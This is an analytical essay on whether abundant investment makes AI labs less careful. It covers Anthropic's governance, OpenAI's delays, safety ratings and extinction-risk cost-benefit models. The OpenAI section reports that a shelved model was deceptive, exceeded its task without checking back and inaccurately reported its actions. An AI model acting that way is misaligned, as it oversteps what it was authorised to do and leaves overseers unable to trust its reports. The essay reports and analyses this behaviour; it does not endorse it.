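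Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors do not have to maximize profit. Anthropic tells shareholders that the board must balance their financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, predicts that Anthropic will answer "first and foremost" to shareholders once it is public, though the law doesn't require it to.

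But everyone else has little legal recourse if it happens. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to strike this balance, so people whom an AI system might harm can't sue on these grounds unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

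The trust that is supposed to protect Anthropic's mission has less control over the board than its formal majority implies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains how the seven directors get their seats:

| Directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the vote |
| One | The trust nominates, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must consent |

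The trustees therefore need the founders' cooperation to fill the deciding seat or to remove the person in it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust also cannot make the company's everyday decisions. According to NPR, the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders consent.

None of this lets outside investors force a release, since they cannot even dissolve the trust without the founders. Investors would have to put pressure on the people who already run the company, mainly by affecting their wealth. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $2 billion on paper. NPR puts the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. If that leaves out the founders, the average employee owns about $44 million of shares and would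 lose about $4.4 million in the same fall. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School expects the share price to react whenever a safety decision hurts profits. He also thinks founders and employees might use their combined power over the trust in a dispute over, for example, two more months of testing.

The trustees have no money at stake, so they are better placed to insist on the delay. Employees might insist on it too, since many joined because they worry about AI. Anthropic has been a listed company for less than three weeks, so there is evidence about incentives but not yet about what anyone has done.

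### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also cited the abandoned pause commitments and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

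More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories want AI to develop as fast as possible, and some founded other AI companies and may have commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic. Such a broad group is unlikely to agree on what safe development would require.

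The signatories accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win over investors. They do not claim that investors made the company careless. If they are right, investors value the appearance of caution, which gives a lab a financial reason to maintain it. Whether the lab also has a reason to be cautious depends on how well investors can distinguish real caution from the appearance of it, and most of them cannot inspect a lab's safety work.

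Anthropic had faced similar criticism in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the influence of investors at the stock exchange the day after the statement appeared, promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

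That promise is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, which is that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do but will not slow down on its own. Mowshowitz also says the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That could mean Anthropic is less willing than Amodei suggests, or more willing than it wants investors to know. The second would be a sign of investor pressure, though so far only on what the company writes.

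### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a very well-funded lab can still slow down. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow its work until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had also just been involved in a security incident.

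After the incident, OpenAI stopped some of its research. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

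On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

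The shelved release is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Even a lab that cared only about profit might have held it back, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The August pause is stronger evidence because it affected training, which customers don't see. OpenAI may have feared another incident, and AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, but it still gave up time in a close race.

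OpenAI does not mention investors in its August account, so their role has to be inferred. At the least, they did not prevent the delays. Their money may have helped, since a company with plenty of cash can afford to leave a large training run on hold. OpenAI also has no public share price that would fall on the news. In June it filed preliminary papers for a share offering, but Altman said in September that the company had postponed it.

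### Safety budgets and outside ratings

If extra money made labs more careful, safety spending and staff should have grown along with funding. There is little public data on either, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

In July 2023, half a year after Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Former employees told Fortune that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, estimated that about half of its roughly 30 staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left, leaving about 16. By his count, which excludes staff who worked on other kinds of safety, this part of OpenAI's safety work shrank while the company's resources grew greatly.

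The figures for 2026 support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models as they train and use tools, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The percentage matches the 2023 promise only by coincidence, because it isn't a share of OpenAI's total computing power.

For a comparison between companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade their safety practices:

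| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Every company's grade rose in a year when investment in AI also rose steeply, which is mild evidence against the idea that money makes labs careless. But the institute changed its criteria between editions, and companies can raise their grades by publishing more about what they already do. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The grades predate Anthropic's February decision and OpenAI's delays.

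Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic, although Anthropic had the highest score in all three editions. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic's best grade was only a C+.

### Profits, debt and accidents in other industries

AI has only a few leading labs, and nobody can observe how any of them would have behaved with different investors. Older industries have many more companies, and their accidents are common enough for researchers to count.

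In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents afterwards, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers. Because she looked at profits from before the accidents, it is less likely that the accidents caused the low profits, but bad management could have caused both.

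Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw dealt with that problem in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), using injury records from individual American workplaces. Injury rates were higher when companies had more debt. To find out whether money was the cause, they looked for changes in a company's finances that had nothing to do with how well it ran its workplaces. One was a temporary tax cut on profits that companies brought home from abroad. Another was a swing in oil prices, which changed how much cash an oil producer had for its other businesses. Injuries fell when companies gained cash in these ways and rose when they lost it.

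Suppose a guard for a dangerous machine costs $100 and will save the company $115 in injury costs next year. The company should buy it if it can borrow at 8%, but not if it has to pay 20%, and with no access to credit it can't buy the guard at all. So investors who provide plenty of cheap money could make a company safer, even if they are too optimistic about its profits.

The example works only because the injuries cost the company money. Suppose a safety measure costs a lab $100, saves the lab $20 and spares outsiders $1,000 of harm. A lab that cares only about profit will not pay for it, however much cash it has. Abundant funding helps labs that already want to be careful afford safety measures, but it gives reckless labs no reason to change.

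### The pressure of expectations

A company with plenty of cash can still cut back on safety to satisfy the stock market. If analysts expect a profit of $100 million and a company is on course for $98 million, it can beat the forecast by postponing $3 million of training and maintenance. A company on course for $80 million would miss the forecast anyway, and one on course for $120 million would beat it without cuts.

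*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) compared American companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one in 24 workers in the first group suffered an injury or illness in a year, compared with one in 27 in the second, a difference of roughly 12%. The first group had also increased workloads and cut spending that managers can easily postpone. The study does not prove that forecasts caused the injuries, but general financial trouble cannot easily explain the pattern, because the companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries.

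The link was weaker where unions were stronger, and where a company's insurance premiums rose more steeply with injury claims. Market pressure therefore seems to do the most harm when oversight is weak and accidents cost the company little. Both conditions are more likely for a rare AI disaster than for a factory injury.

Private equity buyouts help separate the effect of debt from the effect of the stock market. A buyout takes a listed company off the market but usually leaves it with much more debt, so injuries should rise if debt matters most. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after buyouts of listed American companies. One possible reason is that the companies no longer had to meet market expectations, though new owners often also change how a company runs its workplaces.

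Going public can also affect research that takes years to pay off, including much safety research. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that applied but withdrew. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, which would distort a simple comparison, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after a company applied. A falling market leads more companies to withdraw but should not otherwise affect the quality of their inventions years later.

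Bernstein found that going public did not reduce the number of patents a company produced, but the quality of its own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less valuable work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying inventions from elsewhere. Safety researchers at Anthropic could also leave, since the offering let employees start selling their shares. But Bernstein measured patents, not safety, and a frontier lab that goes public with more than $100 billion in cash is very different from the typical company in the sample.

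Both forces now apply to Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so it should have enough cash to pay for safety. But it has committed about $800 billion to computing power, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Like debt, those commitments make it costly for the company to stop growing.

Expectations are high as well. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months to reach $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz calls "not good growth". Its adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of revenue. Spending another 2% of revenue on safety would have reduced that profit by 18%. Investors who overrate a lab give it more money for safety, but they also set forecasts that are harder to meet without cutting safety spending. Early next year, Anthropic will report a full quarter's results to public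 shareholders for the first time.

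## How much danger would outweigh the gains?

Overoptimistic investment may make society both richer and less safe, so weighing the gains against the danger requires a common scale for money and lives. Economists usually base that scale on how much extra pay people want for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them would together receive $10 million for one expected death. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policies, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

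### Trading growth against extinction

The same economist, Charles Jones, had earlier asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The figures here come from his 2023 working paper on the same question.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. He estimates that an American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. This is less than the 10% gain, so the extra year is worth having. If the risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and society should stop using AI at once.

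As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

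In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling. If life at today's consumption is worth 6, life with unlimited consumption is worth 7. Someone who otherwise expected to stay at today's level would accept a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, for unlimited consumption. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to 7.1%.

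Longer life avoids the ceiling because it adds years of life, which are what extinction would take away. Halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. After discounting, that is worth a third more life, which justifies a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody gets any richer.

Giving more weight to the distant future widens the gap between these results. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on life-extending treatments that do not exist yet.

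Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his own limit at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

### The cost of waiting

Jones's second model compares having AI now with never having it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers waiting, and counts the people who would die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of those deaths. If it could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Launching it would then give people alive today more years on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone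 was below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is worthwhile if safety research reduces the danger faster than people die. If research achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting danger of 20%, the best wait is eight months if the danger falls by a tenth each year and 2.6 years if it halves each year.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone, whatever their age, has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years.

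Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that they should reach AGI quickly, then perhaps pause briefly to test the real system before using it widely. Overoptimistic investment would help with the first step but could make the second harder, because investors who expect large profits will want the system in use.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. Critics in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that people alive today care about humanity's future, and that AI could lead to outcomes worse than death. Bostrom replied that a view based only on existing people's interests could be one part of a fuller moral view, and that he does not endorse it on its own. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

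### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more cautious, though they study damage to the economy, not extinction. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will prove disastrous, but each year without a disaster lowers the chance that it will. If that chance starts at 10%, and a disastrous technology takes five years on average to cause a disaster, the chance falls to 4% after five years without one and to 1.5% after ten.

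Some industries would be unable to give up the technology after a disaster, so it makes sense to adopt it gradually. A faster-improving technology can justify a longer wait, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Suppose the new technology starts out 10% more productive than the old one, which improves by 1% a year. Suppose also that a disaster would do damage equal to one and a half times the new technology's output, half of the industries using it would be unable to give it up, and society discounts the future at 5% a year. An industry should then wait about five years to adopt the new technology if it improves by 3% a year, but more than seven if it improves by 4.5%.

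Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too soon, and overoptimism would presumably make them adopt it even sooner. But the model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. This rules out one of the main benefits claimed for overoptimistic pioneers, that others learn from their attempts.

### Paying to reduce the danger

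Jones (2025) considers how much society should spend to make AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and safety work could eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

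These amounts look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to treat ten years of spending as if it cost one year's consumption. If all ten years count, Jones's main assumptions justify no spending at a 1% risk, but about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk. The case for heavy spending therefore depends on a higher estimate of the danger. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

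### A break-even point for overoptimism

Overoptimism affects how much people invest in AI, so the relevant comparison is between the gain from the extra investment and the danger it adds. Suppose overoptimism leads to $1.33 trillion of extra investment, a little less than two years of capital expenditure by the four largest spenders. Before counting any harm, society gained 30 for every 100 invested in the hypothetical project at the start. At that rate, the net gain from the extra investment is $400 billion. A catastrophe that killed 330 million people, about the population of the United States, would cost $3,300 trillion if each death is valued at $10 million.

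break-even added probability = net gain / cost of catastrophe = $0.4 trillion / $3,300 trillion ≈ 0.012%

The extra investment is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability of catastrophe by less than about 0.012 percentage points, or one chance in 8,250. At that threshold, each of the 330 million people gains about $1,200 in exchange for a risk close to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a road accident. The gain is small compared with a year's consumption, so the choice of *γ* hardly affects the result.

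The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added probability that cancels the gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.012 |
| Net gain of $100 billion | 0.003 |
| Net gain of $4 trillion | 0.12 |
| Each life valued at $5 million | 0.024 |
| Each life valued at $15 million | 0.008 |
| Catastrophe valued at $543.5 trillion | 0.074 |
| All 8.2 billion people counted, at $10 million each | 0.0005 |
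| 10 million billion future people counted, at $10 million each | 0.0000000004 |

The $4 trillion gain assumes that each extra dollar yields $4 of benefits, the conservative estimate given earlier for research. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calculates the $543.5 trillion valuation by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each life at only $50,000, so the valuation is probably far too low.

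The break-even probability depends most on which people are counted. Raising the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million cuts it to a third. Counting everyone alive instead of 330 million people cuts it to a twenty-fifth, and counting all possible future people makes it about 30 million times smaller. The starting case counts only 330 million people, which is hard to defend for a disaster that would kill everyone and makes the extra investment look better than it should.

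This calculation may be too harsh because it leaves out medical benefits. Suppose the extra money brought forward by one month a technology that halved the world's deaths. That would save about 2.6 million lives, enough to offset an added extinction risk of 0.03 percentage points. This figure does not depend on the value of a life, because both the benefit and the risk are measured in lives. It is about 60 times the table's break-even probability for the whole world. Anyone who expects AI to prevent deaths on that scale soon should therefore tolerate more danger than the financial gain alone would justify.

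### Added danger and total danger

The calculation depends on how much the extra money changes the danger. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone could still welcome the investment if she thought it left that chance unchanged. But if she put the chance at only 0.1% and thought the extra money accounted for a fifth of it, she should oppose the investment, because 0.02 percentage points is above the break-even point.

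Nobody has measured the added danger, and estimates of total danger are too rough to show it. In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate varied by five percentage points between questions, which is about 400 times the break-even probability. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since more money raises the danger in some race models and lowers it in others.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger from each month that a powerful system exists from the danger of each step to a more powerful one. Going faster directly reduces only the first kind, and in Gan's race model it also leaves less time for safety research. The net effect depends on how much protection that research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an argument that faster technological progress can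 make extinction less likely by bringing safety sooner. If that is right, the added danger from going faster could be zero or negative.

With so little evidence, people tend to estimate the added danger from how great they think the total danger is. The table shows how large an increase in danger would cancel the $400 billion gain.

| Danger without the extra money | Relative increase that cancels the gain |
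|---|---|
| 0.01% | 121% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.024% |

Two people who agree on every other number can still reach opposite conclusions about the extra investment if they estimate the danger differently. Someone who puts the danger at 0.01% should approve of the investment unless it more than doubles the danger, while someone who puts it at 50% should oppose the investment if it raises the danger by even one part in 4,000.

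People who think catastrophe is certain cannot believe that extra money makes it more likely, but they may believe that it makes catastrophe come sooner. At Jones's value of $250,000 per year of life, losing two days each would cost 330 million people about $450 billion in total, which is more than the entire gain.

### Can extinction have a price?

The break-even calculation uses the figure of $10 million per person, or $3,300 trillion in total, only to value a very small extra risk to each person, and people do accept such risks for money. The figure is meaningless as a price for extinction, because nobody would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death, and the total is more than a century of American output. The method becomes unreliable when the added danger is large. For a 20% risk, a model like Jones's, in which each extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, is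 a better guide.

Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would justify lower limits. One reason is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In one version of his 2025 calculation, Jones gives a modest weight to future people, which triples the loss from extinction and lowers the break-even probability from 0.012 to 0.004 percentage points.

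Counting every possible future person makes the calculation useless for most decisions. Häggström explains that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now, but 10 billion if 10 million billion future people count too. On that basis, almost any project with a remote chance of causing extinction would be unacceptable. Decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Häggström takes such calculations seriously but does not treat them as decisive.

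In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning, because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who agreed to them. Much of the $400 billion might go to AI's customers, while the danger would fall on everyone. Häggström concedes that giving each person a veto would stop almost every large engineering project. He argues that AI companies need democratic consent instead, which would require elections where AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it.

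## Would cooling the market make AI safer?

People who think overoptimism adds too much danger might want governments to discourage it, or might even welcome a crash. Officials have tools for cooling a financial boom, though they normally use them to protect banks and the economy. Less money would probably slow AI development, but the effect on safety would depend on which labs lost funding and what they cut. An early limit on borrowing seems more likely to help than a sudden crash.

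### Tools for cooling a boom

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Make borrowing dearer and future profits worth less today | Hurt every other borrower too |
| Limits on borrowing to buy shares | Reduce how much optimists can buy | Do not affect companies that spend their own profits |
| Lending rules for banks and insurers | Make AI loans more expensive or cap their total | Borrowers can go to bond markets and private funds |
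| Disclosure of commitments and depreciation | Shows investors costs they may have missed | Does not help if investors are wrong about revenue |
| Easier short selling | Lets pessimists push prices down | Works only on listed shares |

Higher interest rates are a poor way to slow purchases of AI chips in particular. Suppose a chip earns a steady income for six years and a railway does so for 30. If investors raise the return they require from 6% to 8%, the chip loses 6% of its value and the railway loses 18%. A share whose payouts grow 4% a year forever would lose half its value. Labs would therefore find it harder to sell shares, but a hyperscaler with plenty of cash would still find most chips worth buying. Higher rates would also do undeserved harm to builders of houses and power stations.

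Central banks also set interest rates mainly to control inflation. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) warns that raising rates to control inflation could make asset prices fall sharply. AI companies may already be making credit more expensive for everyone by borrowing so much.

Limits on borrowing to buy shares act more directly on optimists. If the most optimistic investors in a lab have $50 billion and can borrow another $50 billion, they can buy $100 billion of shares by themselves. If they can't borrow, the lab has to set a price that less optimistic investors will accept. Such limits also make a crash less severe. Someone who borrows half the price of her shares loses 40% of her own money when they fall 20%, and if her lender then makes her sell, prices fall further. In July 2026 the Bank of England found that this kind of borrowing had increased significantly, according to Regulation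 Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), propose special rules for banks that lend to the AI sector. Banks would have to fund more of each loan with shareholders' money and would face a limit on their total lending to the sector. The first rule would have a modest effect. If shareholders require 12% and other funding costs 5%, a bank that funds 8% of a loan with shareholders' money needs to earn about 5.6% to cover its costs. Doubling that share raises the figure to 6.1%. This might deter a data-centre company that is already deep in debt, but a hyperscaler could sell bonds instead. A limit on total lending is harder to avoid, though private credit funds could still make the loans. Similar rules for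 insurers would partly prevent this, since insurers invest in those funds.

The Bank of England has warned about AI but has not tightened its general rules. It kept a 2% capital buffer for banks, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), and later planned to lower some minimum capital requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Those rules cover all lending, so tightening them would have hurt businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

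Disclosure is cheaper and does less harm if officials are wrong about the bubble. Companies could publish everything they have promised to pay for, including the rent and debts they guarantee for separate companies, and show what their profits would be if chips lasted three years instead of six. But an investor who expects AI revenue to grow tenfold probably won't change her mind over depreciation. The effects of making short selling easier are also uncertain, since prices did not fall when Kaplan and colleagues made more shares available to short sellers.

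Even strict limits on borrowing would leave a lot of investment untouched. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about 40% of the capital expenditure that the four largest spenders plan for the year. Much of the rest comes from the profits of their existing businesses.

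### Official warnings

Official warnings about AI finance grew stronger during 2026. In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing. By June the BIS called share valuations elevated, especially for companies at the centre of AI development. BIS economists calculated that, to justify their share prices, the largest companies would often have to increase their earnings faster than even successful technology companies had when they were younger and smaller.

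The BIS also warned that competition could push AI companies into the mutual overspending described earlier, until the sector as a whole loses money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models this competition and finds that companies invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify. Such overinvestment is a reason to cool the market even if investors have judged AI's prospects correctly.

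In October the IMF named a fall in AI-related prices as one of three main risks to financial markets, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If one of those companies gets into trouble, its backers could lose both their investment and the sales they expected.

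The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth, which gives governments a reason not to restrain that investment.

All three institutions are mainly concerned with financial stability. The Bank of England discusses recent failures to control AI agents, but as a threat to the operations of financial firms. Officials could protect the banks completely without making the race between labs any safer.

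### Could officials act in time?

To cool a bubble before it bursts, officials have to recognize it, and the economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can do so reliably. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this view on American industries since 1928. Like Haddad and colleagues, they counted a price rise as steep if an industry's shares beat the market by at least 100 percentage points in two years, and they found 40 cases. In 21 of them, the shares crashed, meaning they fell by at least 40% within the next two years.

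| Gain over two years, compared with the market | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 53% |
| 150 percentage points | 80% |

Fama was partly right, because shares that had risen this steeply did about as well as the market on average over the next two years. Some kept rising. American health shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for another three years. Even the shares that did crash took an average of six months to peak after first meeting the test, and rose another 30% in that time. A share that rose from 100 to 130 and then fell 40% would end at 78. An investor who shorted it at 100 would eventually be right, but might run out of money before the price fell.

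If officials stepped in whenever an industry's gain passed 100 points, they would be restraining one that was not about to crash almost half the time. That error rate may be acceptable for disclosure rules but is harder to defend for higher interest rates. Waiting for a gain of 150 points would make false alarms rarer, but companies would have raised much of their money by then.

Officials could also look at other signs of a coming crash. Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, gains had accelerated, companies had issued many new shares, and young companies had outperformed old ones. AI companies show at least some of these signs, since Anthropic and Alphabet have sold a great deal of stock this year and prices have swung widely. The evidence is thin, because there are only 40 cases and several belong to the same boom, but high volatility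 and share sales also predicted crashes in other countries.

Any new rule would also take time to work, because Anthropic has already raised its money and Alphabet's contracts run past 2031. A limit introduced in 2027 would mostly affect future data centres and labs. That could still be a lot of investment, since the Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more financing next year.

### Why debt matters more than share prices

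A crash does more damage when investors have borrowed heavily. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 17 countries since 1870 in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015) and found that recessions were deeper and recoveries slower after bubbles that coincided with a lending boom. Housing bubbles of this kind did the most harm, while share bubbles without a lending boom did much less.

Suppose the assets of a data-centre company fall in value from 100 to 60. If shareholders provided all the money, they lose 40 and the company carries on. If the company borrowed 70 of the 100, it is insolvent and its lenders lose at least 10. They may then lend less to other businesses, including ones unrelated to AI.

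Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, and prices then partly recovered. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England found the effects on other markets were limited. A similar fall could do more harm later, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), because a rising share of AI spending relies on long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep it off companies' balance sheets.

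*Leveraged Bubbles* is an imperfect guide to AI because it measures bank lending. Much of the AI debt consists of bonds and private credit, and the largest borrowers are very profitable. But banks also lend to private credit funds, and not all banks are strong. In the IMF's latest test of a severe downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets fell below their required capital, compared with 18% a year earlier.

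Debt also makes it harder for a lab to pause a dangerous project, because the lab must keep paying interest while it waits. A lab that has sold shares can pause without owing such payments, though it would disappoint its shareholders. Limits on borrowing are therefore easier to justify than measures aimed at share prices, because they would reduce the damage from a crash and make it cheaper for a lab to slow down.

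### What labs would do with less money

If investors stopped funding AI, labs without another source of income would be the most likely to fail or sell themselves to a larger company. Google and Meta could continue to pay for their AI work with advertising revenue. In most of the race models, fewer labs means less danger, although the effect of giving each lab less money is uncertain.

Companies would also order fewer chips, but the surviving labs might at first have as much computing power as before, or more. If their budgets halved and the price of computing fell by 60% because bankrupt data centres sold it cheaply, they could buy 25% more than before. Smaller and less careful developers could afford more too. The cheap computing would last only a few years, until the old chips wore out, but those years could matter if AI is close to becoming dangerous.

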